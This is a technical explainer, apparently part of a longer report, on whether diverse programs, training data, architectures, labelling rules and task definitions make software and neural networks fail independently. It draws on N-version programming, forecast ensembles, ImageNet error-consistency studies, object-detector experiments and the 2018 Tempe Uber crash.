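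Comparing averages can also be misleading, because eight of the 27 programs failed fewer than 37 times, so each of them alone did better than the average three-version system. Nobody could have picked them out in advance, since all 27 had passed their 200 tests. But a developer who spent the budget for three versions on one program would presumably hope to get one about as reliable as those eight.

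Cost might decide whether N-version programming is worth using, but the evidence on this is poor. Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment, by Shimeall and Leveson, that had compared it with other uses of the same resources. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) argues that the gain is real but too small to be cost-effective compared with other kinds of fault tolerance. That judgement may need revising, because language models have made extra programs much cheaper to write. However, The Shape of Code reports that a 2026 replication with coding agents again found many more coincident failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

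Hatton's argument therefore holds as a comparison with a typical single version. It is still unknown whether three versions are more reliable than one version built with three times the effort. Neither approach comes near the most demanding reliability targets. American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so rare that engineers usually work with a limit of one in a billion per hour or per landing, and Knight and Leveson knew of no demonstration that N-version programming could guarantee this.

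### When teams build models from the same data

The students wrote rules by hand. Teams that build statistical or learned models also have their data in common, and the COVID-19 pandemic produced a large natural experiment with such teams. In the United States, research groups sent their forecasts to a common hub, which combined them into one. A group of models combined in this way is called an ensemble. The groups chose their own methods. Some simulated the spread of infection, others extrapolated from past figures, and others trained neural networks.

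Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, ask why the ensemble was not much better than its members. They measure each forecast against a baseline that assumes the latest figure will stay the same. Between April 2020 and November 2021, the median of 28 models had an error 13% smaller than the baseline's, and the ensemble's error was 34% smaller. But the best single model came within about one percentage point of the ensemble. They calculate that 28 models, each only 5% better than the baseline, would together have achieved a 97% improvement if their errors had been unbiased and uncorrelated.

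The 97% is too high because Dudley and Eisenberg divide the size of a typical error by 28. Averaging 28 uncorrelated errors divides their variance by 28, but it divides the size of a typical error only by the square root of 28, which is about 5.3. This gives an improvement of about 82%, which is still far above 34%, so their main point holds.

Correlation can account for most of the gap. If N models are equally good and each pair of them has an error correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the size of a typical error by

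√((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

Dudley and Eisenberg found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the models they examined. With 28 models, the factor is then 0.78. If each model is 13% better than the baseline, the ensemble should be about 32% better, which is close to the 34% it achieved. The agreement is partly luck, because the correlations come from forecasts of cases and the 34% from a study of forecasts of deaths, and the real models were not equally good. But by the formula, the number of teams matters little once their errors are this similar. Twenty-eight such models reduce the error no more than 1.6 independent ones would, and even an unlimited number would be only about 33% better than the baseline.

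Dudley and Eisenberg also sorted the models into four clusters, and the average correlation within a cluster was 0.91. They attribute this to a narrow set of methods and inputs. Most teams relied on the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and only a few added other data, such as people's movements or virus levels in wastewater. They think incentives made this worse, because each team tried to make its own forecast as accurate as possible and nobody rewarded a forecast for being usefully different.

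Some of this correlation would remain even if the teams had nothing in common, because some errors come from the data rather than the models. If a state publishes a backlog of old cases in one week, every forecast for that week will be too low, however good the models are. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, every input to the radar programs had a correct answer that a program could work out. A correlation of 0.60 between forecasters therefore can't be compared directly with the excess failures in that experiment.

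Nobody knew in advance which model would be best, so the ensemble had one clear advantage in roughly matching the best one, while the median model did much worse. Ensembles don't always do this well. In the equivalent project for influenza, the ensemble came second in 2021 and fifth out of 17 in 2022.

### What separation leaves in place

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish cognitive diversity from random variation in human error. People make many mistakes more or less at random, such as typing *i* for *j*. Keeping teams apart is a good defence against these, because one team can't copy another's slip and is unlikely to make the same one by chance, so they regard separation as the basic first step. But mistakes also depend on the task. Two people who tackle the same problem in the same way may well misunderstand it in the same way, even if they never meet. Cognitive diversity means that the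 teams think about the problem differently enough to be prone to different misunderstandings.

Separating teams isn't enough to make their mistakes different. Some of Knight and Leveson's students were 3,000 miles apart. They ranged from undergraduates to doctoral students, and a few had degrees in subjects such as astronomy, biology or physics. Yet they gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which parts of the problem had been hardest. They had all learned much the same geometry and could look things up in the same books. If a student's question exposed a flaw in the specification, everyone received the same correction by e-mail. Separation also doesn't remove errors in a shared specification or a shared set of training examples.

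To get cognitive diversity, a manager has to give the teams different problems, or at least different ways to approach the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini expect the most benefit from differences introduced early, such as different required behaviour or different basic algorithms, and much less from having one team write in C and the other in assembly language. They admit that there are no statistics on which of these measures work best. An experiment would need many versions and a lot of money, and its result might not apply to the next project.

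Knight and Leveson ended with a comparison to hardware. Engineers who build critical hardware work out how two designs could fail from the same cause and then change them to make this less likely, rather than just hoping that the designs will have different flaws.

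## Do separate training data, architectures and training runs make networks err differently?

Two neural networks trained for the same task usually make most of the same mistakes. Repeating the training or changing the network's architecture changes little except in borderline cases. Using separately collected data together with a different training method makes more difference. But in the most favourable comparison described below, both networks were still wrong on the same image more than twice as often as they would have been if they failed independently.

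In the late 1990s, researchers were already asking how to make networks fail differently. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes work by Partridge, Krzanowski and others on networks that recognise characters. These researchers found that the benefit of a second network depends partly on whether failing networks give the same wrong answer, and that careful planning of the training can promote diversity, but they offered little practical advice on how to plan it. Character recognition also suits voting unusually well, because a network that reads letters can give 25 different wrong answers.

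### Six ways to vary a network

Developers can vary a network at several points, listed here roughly from the weakest change to the strongest:

- Random seed. Training starts from random weights, and the seed is the number that determines them. Two runs with different seeds end with different weights, so a picture on the border between "dog" and "wolf" may fall on one side in one network and on the other side in the other.
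- Data order. The training program works through the examples in a random order. A new order has much the same effect as a new seed.
- Resampled data. Each network gets a different random selection from one collection. This could matter for rare things. If ten pictures show a wheelchair, one network may get eight of them and the other two.
- Architecture, meaning how the network's calculations fit together. A convolutional network combines small neighbouring patches of an image, while a transformer compares patches from all over it. They might therefore rely on different clues, such as the texture of an animal's fur or its outline.
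- Training objective, meaning the quantity that the training program tries to improve. In supervised training this is the match with the labels, so the network needs only the clues that separate the listed categories. In contrastive training it is the match between things that belong together, such as a photograph and its caption, so the network may pick up details that no label mentions.
- Separately collected data. A different collection has different gaps and different accidental patterns. This is the only change on the list that can supply things missing from the original pictures.

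### Images that nearly every network gets wrong

Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained variants of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and compared their answers on 50,000 test photographs. They usually changed one thing at a time, such as the seed, the data order, the architecture or the rule for adjusting the weights. In one case, they trained the networks on non-overlapping sets of images.

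Their measure, error consistency, is based on how often two networks are both right or both wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For two equally accurate networks, κ equals the phi correlation. κ was about 0.7 whatever the researchers changed. A new architecture made no more difference than small random variations in the graphics processors.

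A phi of 0.7 is very high. For two versions from the same process, phi equals Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)), where θ is the difficulty function and p is the average failure rate. The denominator is the largest variance possible at that failure rate, and difficulty reaches it only if, for every image, either all networks fail or none do. At a phi of 0.7, the variance of difficulty is 70% of that maximum.

The 13 networks also tended to be right and wrong on the same photographs. All of them were right on 48.2% of the photographs and all were wrong on 14.3%. The average network was right 69% of the time, so if the photographs had been equally difficult and the networks had failed independently, all 13 would have been right on less than 1% of the photographs and all wrong on practically none.

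Meding and colleagues then repeated the count with 11 networks chosen to be as different as possible. These included a transformer, a recurrent network (which feeds its own output back in), a highly compressed network and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. At least ten of the 11 were right on 46.0% of the images, and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%.

Wrong labels explain only a little of this, although about 6% of the test photographs are mislabeled. In a test with pairs of images, people with no experience of machine learning could pick the one that networks misclassify in 81% of cases. In a follow-up experiment, the networks did worse on photographs that contained several kinds of object or showed an object in an unusual way. Their average accuracy was 64% on images with one clear main subject and 37% on images where observers saw no main subject. Some of the shared failures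 may therefore come from allowing only one label per photograph, rather than from anything the networks have in common.

When the researchers removed the images on which nearly all networks agreed, κ fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. They conclude that the networks do differ and that the very easy and very hard images hide the differences. They point out that pairs of networks could still have agreed on the remaining images, but removing the near-unanimous cases is bound to lower agreement somewhat. The developer of a safety system also can't remove the hard images, which are the ones where a second channel needs to help.

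### Different data and a different objective

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, reached a more encouraging result by including networks that had never trained on ImageNet. They collected 82 models and compared most of them with ResNet-50, a standard network. They limited the main comparison to models with 74% to 78% accuracy on the ImageNet test images, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result. For each pair, they measured how often exactly one network was right and how accurate the two were when their outputs were averaged.

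The table shows six of these pairs. The joint failures and phi correlations were calculated from the published figures, using an accuracy of 76.2% for the standard network.

| Second network | Main difference | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Phi | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Seed | 8.5% | 19.6% | 0.77 | 77.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 11.4% | 17.8% | 0.68 | 78.7% |
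| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | Architecture | 14.7% | 17.3% | 0.60 | 78.9% |
| SimCLR | Objective | 12.8% | 17.7% | 0.65 | 78.4% |
| CLIP-S | Data and objective | 16.9% | 15.6% | 0.54 | 80.4% |
| ALIGN | Data and objective, no ImageNet training | 23.0% | 12.7% | 0.37 | 83.4% |

ALIGN learned from pictures and captions, and chose among the ImageNet categories using only their names. It was slightly less accurate than the standard network, but averaging the two raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, while averaging the standard network with a second training run of itself added only one. Both networks were wrong on 12.7% of the images, still well above the roughly 5.8% expected if they had failed independently.

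The researchers also found that the remaining differences split by category. CLIP-S was better at man-made objects and ResNet-50 at animals and other natural things, and each tended to be more confident where it was better. The researchers suspect this comes from how people collected the pictures. Networks that differed only in architecture showed no such split.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of new data. A model trained on a different collection usually has a different objective and architecture too, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that the pairs with the largest differences tend to have both different data and different objectives. A result from one of their models suggests that more data of the same kind has little effect. The model is a transformer with ordinary supervised training on a much larger version of ImageNet. When they paired it with the standard network,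 exactly one of the two was right on 12.5% of the images, which is within the range for architecture alone.

Training on the same labels also seems to make networks' errors more similar. Fitting ALIGN's last step to ImageNet labels raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 84.7%, but also raised its phi correlation with the standard network from 0.37 to 0.49. The pair still failed together less often, on 11.1% of the images instead of 12.7%, because ALIGN was much more accurate. Choosing the pair with the lower correlation would therefore have led to more shared failures.

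### The price of splitting the data

If collecting a second data set costs too much, a developer might divide the existing one between two networks. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, tried this with small convolutional networks on two public data sets, using handwritten letters from EMNIST and tiny photographs in ten categories from CIFAR-10. They trained pairs of networks with the same or separate data, the same or different architectures, and the same or different rules for choosing the random starting weights, and tested all eight combinations ten times each.

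Using different architectures or starting weights barely changed the correlation between the networks' errors. Using separate training data lowered it, but the networks also became less accurate. The joint failures in the table are again derived from the published averages.

| Collection | Pair of networks | Average accuracy | Phi | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | Everything the same | 91.2% | 0.71 | 6.5% |
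| EMNIST | Everything separate | 89.6% | 0.58 | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Everything the same | 72.3% | 0.73 | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Everything separate | 66.3% | 0.65 | 25.9% |

The more diverse pair failed together as often as the other pair on the letters, to within rounding, and more often on the photographs. Its lower correlation therefore did not benefit a system that needs only one working channel.

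The fall in accuracy is puzzling. The researchers say that they trained every network on half of the data to keep the comparison fair, so two separate halves should have been about as good as one shared half. In practice, splitting a dataset leaves each network with fewer examples than it could have had. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an ensemble of networks trained on random subsets was no better than one network trained on all the data.

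Meding and colleagues found no visible benefit from separate images, whereas Gottschalk and colleagues did. The sizes of the image collections may explain the difference, because two random halves of a very large collection contain nearly the same mixture of things, while halves of a small one differ more by chance. Whatever the size, both halves lack images from places where nobody took pictures.

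The two networks' errors were most strongly correlated when the networks were confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by the networks' combined uncertainty. When the training data, architectures and training runs were all separate, the correlation was about 0.25 in the most uncertain group and almost 1 in the most confident one. So if both networks are confident and one is wrong, the other is almost certainly wrong too. A few of these cases may be test images with wrong labels. Even within the most uncertain group, the tests rejected independence, which supports the warning by Littlewood and colleagues about multiplying failure rates within classes of demands.

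The researchers had hoped that redundancy would reduce the amount of testing that a driverless car needs. By their most favourable estimate, showing directly that the car's vision is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled images, while two independent networks would need about 52 million. But for rare failures the phi correlation has much the same effect as beta does for hardware, so a correlation of only 0.01 limits the reduction to a factor of about 100. At 0.58, the lowest value in the table, the reduction is less than a factor of two. A developer can't just assume that the correlation is low, and by the researchers' calculation, proving it would take about as many images as testing the whole system directly.

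### Training networks to disagree

Developers can also train networks to disagree. Gottschalk and colleagues trained two networks together and, whenever one gave a wrong answer, penalized the other for assigning probability to the same answer. A mild penalty reduced the correlation from about 0.7 to 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. The strongest penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

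With five networks and a strong penalty, one network remained 91% accurate, but the others fell to between 39% and 73%. The share of letters that at least three of the five got right dropped from 92% to 64%. Without the penalty, a majority of the five was right little more often than a single network. If networks with the same accuracy had erred independently, a majority of five would have been right more than 99% of the time.

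A different penalty, aimed directly at the correlation between the networks' errors, made it negative. The theory of forced diversity allows negative correlation, but nobody can assume it in practice. However, this penalty improved the combined answers less than the milder method did. A network can avoid another's mistakes by making new ones, so training can reduce the correlation without making the system safer.

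The second network can avoid the penalty for sharing a wrong answer by giving either the right answer or a different wrong one. A different wrong answer is useful to a comparator, which only has to detect disagreement, but much less useful to a system that must always act.

### Five detectors and five cameras

A driverless vehicle has to find objects as well as name them, so one image can contain several successes and failures. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two measures for this. An item is either a real object or a false alarm from any of the versions. A version gets a real object wrong by missing it, and a false alarm wrong by reporting it. Then

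coverage = 1 − average over images of (items that every version got wrong / all items)

certainty = 1 − average over images of (items that at least one version got wrong / all items)

Coverage is the best result that a perfect method of combining the versions could achieve, and certainty is the result if every error got through. For example, two detectors might examine a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one also finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog, so coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. An older pair of measures would give zero for both, because it counts a whole image as wrong after any mistake.

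Nagao and Machida collected 2,000 images from each of five cameras on a car in the CARLA driving simulator. One camera was in the centre, and the others were 30 or 60 centimetres to either side. They compared two systems. One ran five detectors with different architectures on the centre camera's images, and the other ran a single detector, YOLOv8n, on the images from all five cameras.

They also combined the outputs by voting and measured the result by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that penalises missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes. The table shows the scores when the vote accepts any object that at least half of the versions report.

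| Versions | Detectors: coverage | Detectors: certainty | Detectors: mAP | Cameras: coverage | Cameras: certainty | Cameras: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.580 | 0.845 | 0.767 | 0.436 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.560 | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.402 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.609 | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.394 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.559 | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.374 |

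Five detectors left 4.4% of the items uncovered, compared with 9.7% for five cameras and 19.4% for one detector with one camera. Most of the improvement from extra detectors came with the second one.

Voting did not always turn this coverage into accuracy. The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588 alone. Four detectors together scored 0.609, but adding the fifth and weakest, SSD, lowered the score to 0.559 even though coverage rose. The peak at four may also be partly due to the voting rule, which requires two votes out of three and three out of five but only two out of four. With the cameras, every additional version made the vote worse, and requiring all versions to agree was worse still.

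The comparison is unfair to the cameras. Nagao and Machida defined the correct answers by what was visible from the centre camera. An object close to the car appears in a different place from 60 centimetres to the side, so a correct box can count as an error. If a side camera alone had a view of a pedestrian behind a parked van, its detection would count as a false alarm. The furthest cameras scored only 0.206 and 0.243 on their own. A system that first worked out where each object was in the world, and only then voted, might do much better. (How far different kinds of sensor fail independently is a separate question.)

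Coverage also has a weakness as a safety measure, because false alarms can increase it. Suppose an image contains one child and both detectors miss her, so coverage is zero. If one detector also reports a car that isn't there, the image counts as having two items, and the other detector got one of them right by not reporting it. Coverage rises to 1/2, although the child is still undetected. A coverage of 0.956 therefore doesn't mean that 95.6% of the real objects were found by at least one detector. A developer would do better to count missed objects and false alarms separately.

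Nagao and Machida then tested all 21 pairs and 35 groups of three from seven detectors. Combining closely related detectors added the least coverage. Three YOLO models together had a coverage of 0.869, less than YOLOv8n had when paired with the unrelated RT-DETR. But the pair with the highest coverage, FCOS and SSD at 0.929, scored at most 0.551 after voting, below the 0.570 that FCOS scored alone. No pair scored above 0.591, hardly better than RetinaNet alone.

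One recommended way to choose a third detector is to pick one that has low certainty with each of the first two, since this indicates that it behaves differently. But low certainty may also just mean the detector is poor. With only a few candidates, it is simpler to measure the joint failures of each possible group.

All of these results come from one simulated town. The paper does not give the detectors' training data, so the differences between them may not come from architecture alone.

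Gottschalk and colleagues had earlier tried a toy version of the camera experiment. Five networks learned to recognise handwritten digits shown as three-dimensional shapes, each from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was only about 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that read the same flat letters. Combining the digit networks' outputs did help, raising accuracy from 70% for one network to 89% for five. But each network had to be trained and tested on its own view, and the individual networks were only 70% to 82% accurate, so some of the improvement made up for that low accuracy.

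### What can undo the gain

Shared pre-trained weights are probably the easiest way to lose diversity without noticing, because two networks can have different names, developers and final training and still start from the same model. None of these experiments isolates the effect, but the detector results contain a hint of it. RetinaNet and FCOS both use ResNet-50 to extract features from the image, and of the six partners for FCOS, RetinaNet gave the lowest coverage despite being the most accurate detector, at 0.913 compared with 0.917 to 0.929 for the others. The differences are small, and RetinaNet may instead have produced fewer of the false alarms that raise coverage. A proper test would compare pairs of networks that differ only in whether both networks in the pair started from the same weights.

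Wrong labels can make networks seem to share fewer or more errors than they do. When the same kind of wrong label appears in both the training and test images, two networks can learn the same mistake, which the test then counts as correct. A wrong label in the test set alone can make two networks appear to fail together when both classified the image correctly. Before drawing conclusions from a measured correlation between errors, developers should look at the images that all their networks supposedly got wrong.

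Even a well-tested pair of networks can lose its diversity when somebody improves one of them. Bloomfield and colleagues report an experiment from TIGARS, their project on driverless vehicles, with a network that classified computer traffic as clean or as an attack. They trained it on 40% of about a million sessions, retrained it with another 40% added, and tested both versions on the same 170,603 sessions. Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that the earlier version had classified correctly.

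That is less than 0.5% of the test sessions, but an accuracy of 99% leaves only about 1,700 errors. Nearly half of them were therefore new, allowing for rounding in the published figures. The researchers call the new errors regression faults, after the faults a repair introduces into ordinary software, and they found them in ensembles too.

Retraining a camera network might improve its own test results but make it stop recognising a kind of obstacle that the laser scanner also misses. Both would then fail together on obstacles that the camera used to detect. Bloomfield and colleagues did not study whether this happens, but they saw no reason to rule it out. Developers would need to test the pair again after retraining either channel, especially on the cases that only one of the two had got right before.

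### One larger model or several networks?

The ImageNet results give considerable support to the argument that money for a second network would be better spent on making the first one larger and training it on more data. MPL, one of the strongest models that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues examined, was trained on 300 million images and misclassified only 9.8% of the test photographs. ResNet-50 and ALIGN, the most diverse pair in the main comparison, both misclassified the same 12.7%. Even a system that always chose the correct answer when either network had it would have made more errors with that pair than MPL made alone.

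Adding a weaker network to a strong one can also reduce accuracy. Averaging the outputs of MPL and ResNet-50 lowered it from 90.2% to 89.0%.

A second channel can still be useful if it catches the first channel's errors, even when it doesn't raise average accuracy. ResNet-50 was right and MPL wrong on about 1.7% of the photographs, or roughly a sixth of MPL's errors. Averaging lost these correct answers, but a system that stops whenever either channel reports danger could use them. However, ResNet-50 was wrong and MPL right on nearly 16% of the photographs, so pairing a strong network with a weak one would cause many false alarms for every real error caught. The best partner would be both accurate and different, but it would be expensive.

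A larger model also does not necessarily learn everything that a smaller one does. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined BiT-1k, which was 82.9% accurate, with models that were at most 77.4% accurate, and reached 86.7%. This may overstate the benefit of combining models, since they selected the partners by how much they raised accuracy. They also tested pairs of networks on Pascal VOC, a different collection of photographs, by joining the features that each network extracts. The best pair, which did not include MPL, scored 91.4%, compared with 90.7% for the best single model. They take this as evidence that differently trained networks learn overlapping features and that no network in the study learned all of them.

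Using several networks doesn't always provide redundancy. In another TIGARS experiment, Bloomfield and colleagues used one network to detect whether a model car was on a straight or in a corner, and then passed the steering to one of two specialised networks. This worked better than a single network in their initial tests. But the first network sometimes selected the wrong specialised network, and no other channel could correct the error.

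None of these experiments compares one large model with several smaller ones given the same money, data or computing time, so they can't show which would then be more accurate. The two options also fail differently in a safety system. A larger model may have fewer blind spots, but in a single-channel system nothing else will reveal those that remain.

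## What can different labelling rules and task definitions catch?

A second labelling rule can expose a mistake that every network has learned from the first set of labels. A second task definition, such as finding where the road is clear instead of naming each object on it, can make the mistake irrelevant. Neither protects against a danger that the developers never considered, and none of the studies described below measured how much either reduces joint failures.

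### A rule that leaves people out

A labelling rule that leaves out wheelchair users affects every network trained on its labels, whatever the network's architecture or seed. A test set labelled by the same rule can't reveal the omission.

*nuScenes* (2020), which describes a public collection of city driving data, has such a rule. It labelled objects in 23 categories, then merged similar ones and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 labels, which left ten for its detection task. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers became "pedestrian". Wheelchairs, pushchairs and personal mobility devices became "void", which put them outside the task. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, because police officers were also rare. The *data card nuScenes* lists 727 labelled boxes for police officers and 503 for wheelchairs, compared with 208,240 for adults. Wheelchairs could therefore have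 been merged into the pedestrian category too.

Suppose two teams train detectors under this rule, and a car brakes if either detector reports a person. The test images show 100,000 people, of whom 228 use wheelchairs, about the same proportion as in nuScenes. Assume that both detectors miss every wheelchair user and, generously, that they fail independently on everyone else. In the last column, one detector was trained on labels that include wheelchair users, and it misses them no more often than it misses other people.

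| Other pedestrians missed by each detector | Joint misses in the test report | Actual joint misses | Actual joint misses with a second labelling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 249 | 477 | 261 |
| 1% | 10 | 238 | 12 |

The test report omits the 228 wheelchair users because nobody labelled them, and it becomes more misleading as the detectors improve. A voter doesn't help, because both channels report "clear" and their agreement looks like confirmation.

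At worst, the network misses every wheelchair user. It might well recognise the upper body of someone sitting down, but this does not raise its test score and may even count as a false alarm. Developers who tune the network for the best score therefore have a reason to train this ability out of it.

### What relabelling has found

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels by comparing them with a trained model's predictions, and five people then judged each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. For ImageNet it was about 6%, but experts who also checked images that the algorithm had not flagged raised the estimate to nearly 20%. More than half of the extra errors were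 photographs for which two labels were valid.

Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 networks on the 1,428 ImageNet photographs for which people had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Some reversal is inevitable, because an answer that matches the wrong label can't match the right one. The choice of photographs also favoured ResNet-50, a network similar to ResNet-18, because its predictions had supplied the corrections. Still, NASNet often gave the same wrong answers as the people who labelled the photographs, though it had never trained on them. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn systematic labelling mistakes more thoroughly, but they could not rule out other causes.

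A different problem in object detection is that many objects have no label at all. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from four public collections. KITTI and Cityscapes show street scenes, and COCO and Pascal VOC show everyday ones. The table gives the errors they found as a percentage of the original number of labels. "Clear objects" are those at least 40 pixels high whose category had a probability of at least 80%, based on the annotators' answers.

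| Collection | No label: all objects | No label: clear objects | Wrong category: all objects | Wrong category: clear objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

KITTI's very high error figure comes partly from regions that its creators had marked "don't care", so much of it reflects the labelling rule rather than carelessness. The figure also depends on how an error is defined. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels equal to between 4% and 76% of the 896 original labels, depending on the minimum size of a person and how sure the annotators had to be.

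Correcting the labels changed the detectors' scores but left their ranking largely the same, as Northcutt and colleagues had found on ImageNet as a whole. This is reassuring for someone choosing between detectors but not for someone combining them, because the ranking would also be stable if all the detectors had learned the same omissions.

### More annotators or different instructions?

A second group of annotators with the same instructions will catch slips, such as a missed click or a badly drawn box, but they will repeat a mistake in the instructions. Separate programming teams repeat mistakes in a shared specification in much the same way.

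Even the slips may not be independent. Penquitt and colleagues had at least 11 people judge the category of each object, but only after others had marked where the objects were. If nobody had marked a cyclist, the judges were never asked about it. When experts checked samples of the finished work, 3.8% to 11.6% of visible objects still had no label, depending on the dataset. The judges also saw the category an earlier annotator had given each object and tended to accept it, although this bias was weak or absent for KITTI. Two groups that start from the same marked locations and categories could therefore make the same mistakes.

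Clear labelling instructions are hard to write. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes about labels for automated driving (*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, 2025). They identified 18 recurring kinds of error, including ambiguous instructions and the lack of a way for annotators to report problems. One researcher had seen confusion over whether to label a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant. Interviews can't show how common each error is, but they suggest that two teams who write their own instructions would settle some unclear cases differently.

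Existing datasets differ in this way. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) labels people pushing a bicycle as "person" and people in wheelchairs as "rider". Training on these labels teaches a detector to notice wheelchair users, while training for the nuScenes task does not. But the two sets of instructions, though written separately, share some gaps. Both exclude animals and various loose objects that people can push around, so neither detector would have learned to stop for an animal.

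Giving each network a different selection from the same labels takes less work. nuScenes trained one network on camera images and another on lidar data, which measures distance with laser pulses. The camera network learned only from objects within 50 metres that were at least 40% visible. The lidar network could learn from any labelled object that returned at least one laser point. A person mostly hidden behind a van might therefore be in one network's training examples and not the other's. Different selections can't help wheelchair users, because the rule excludes them from both networks' training examples.

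Before training starts, developers can also have the same few thousand images labelled under both rules, then review every disagreement and decide which label is right. They then need a test set that doesn't simply apply either rule, such as one where annotators mark everything a careful driver would brake for. None of these studies trained two detectors under separately written rules and counted how often both failed, so they don't show how much of the benefit in the worked example would remain in practice.

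### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

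| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
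| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing categories mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its category and earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the category changed. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crossing, although it could still work out their path from their speed if it classified them consistently.

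By the time the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, only very hard braking could have prevented the collision. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such cases because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the system planned only a gradual slowdown. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

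The sensors had detected something in the road for more than five seconds, and an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. A vote among several object detectors might have categorized the object more consistently, but it would not have changed the rule that made the prediction depend on the category.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. As with Ariane 5, the change removed the fault but did not add a different channel.

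### Asking a different question

A channel that didn't need to name objects would not have depended on the category. Littlewood and Strigini report a general opinion that functional diversity, in which channels use different functions to do their job, is the most effective kind. Like other differences introduced early, it can be more costly and harder to apply correctly than differences introduced later.

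For a driverless car, there are at least three alternatives to naming objects:

| Task | What the network estimates | Errors it can avoid | Errors it can share with an object detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free space | Which parts of the image are clear road | A missing or wrong category | An annotator overlooks an obstacle and marks it as road |
| Occupancy | Which small blocks of space around the car contain something | A missing or wrong category, and an annotator's oversight if the labels come from lidar | The sensors barely register the obstacle |
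| Time to collision | How soon the car will reach something | A wrong category or a wrong estimate of size | The obstacle is invisible against its background |

A free-space label is still right if annotators misname an object, but it can be wrong if they overlook one. A wheelchair user with the wrong label is still not road. If the annotator doesn't notice the person and marks that patch as road, both networks learn from a wrong label. Overlooked objects seem to be the bigger problem. In the relabelling figures for clear objects, they outnumber wrong categories by two to one in KITTI and by about 40 to one in Cityscapes. Some of them lack a label only because the labelling rule excluded them, and a free-space label might still show those as obstacles. Developers who want more protection could take the free-space labels from another source, such as lidar.

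Time to collision is the least dependent on knowing what an object is. If an object of height H is at distance Z, its height in the camera image is h = fH/Z, where f depends on the lens. As the car approaches at speed v, the image grows at the rate hv/Z, so

time to collision = Z/v = h / (growth rate of h)

The object's real size and distance cancel out. For example, something that is 42 pixels high and growing by 20 pixels per second is 2.1 seconds away, whether it is a person or a parked lorry.

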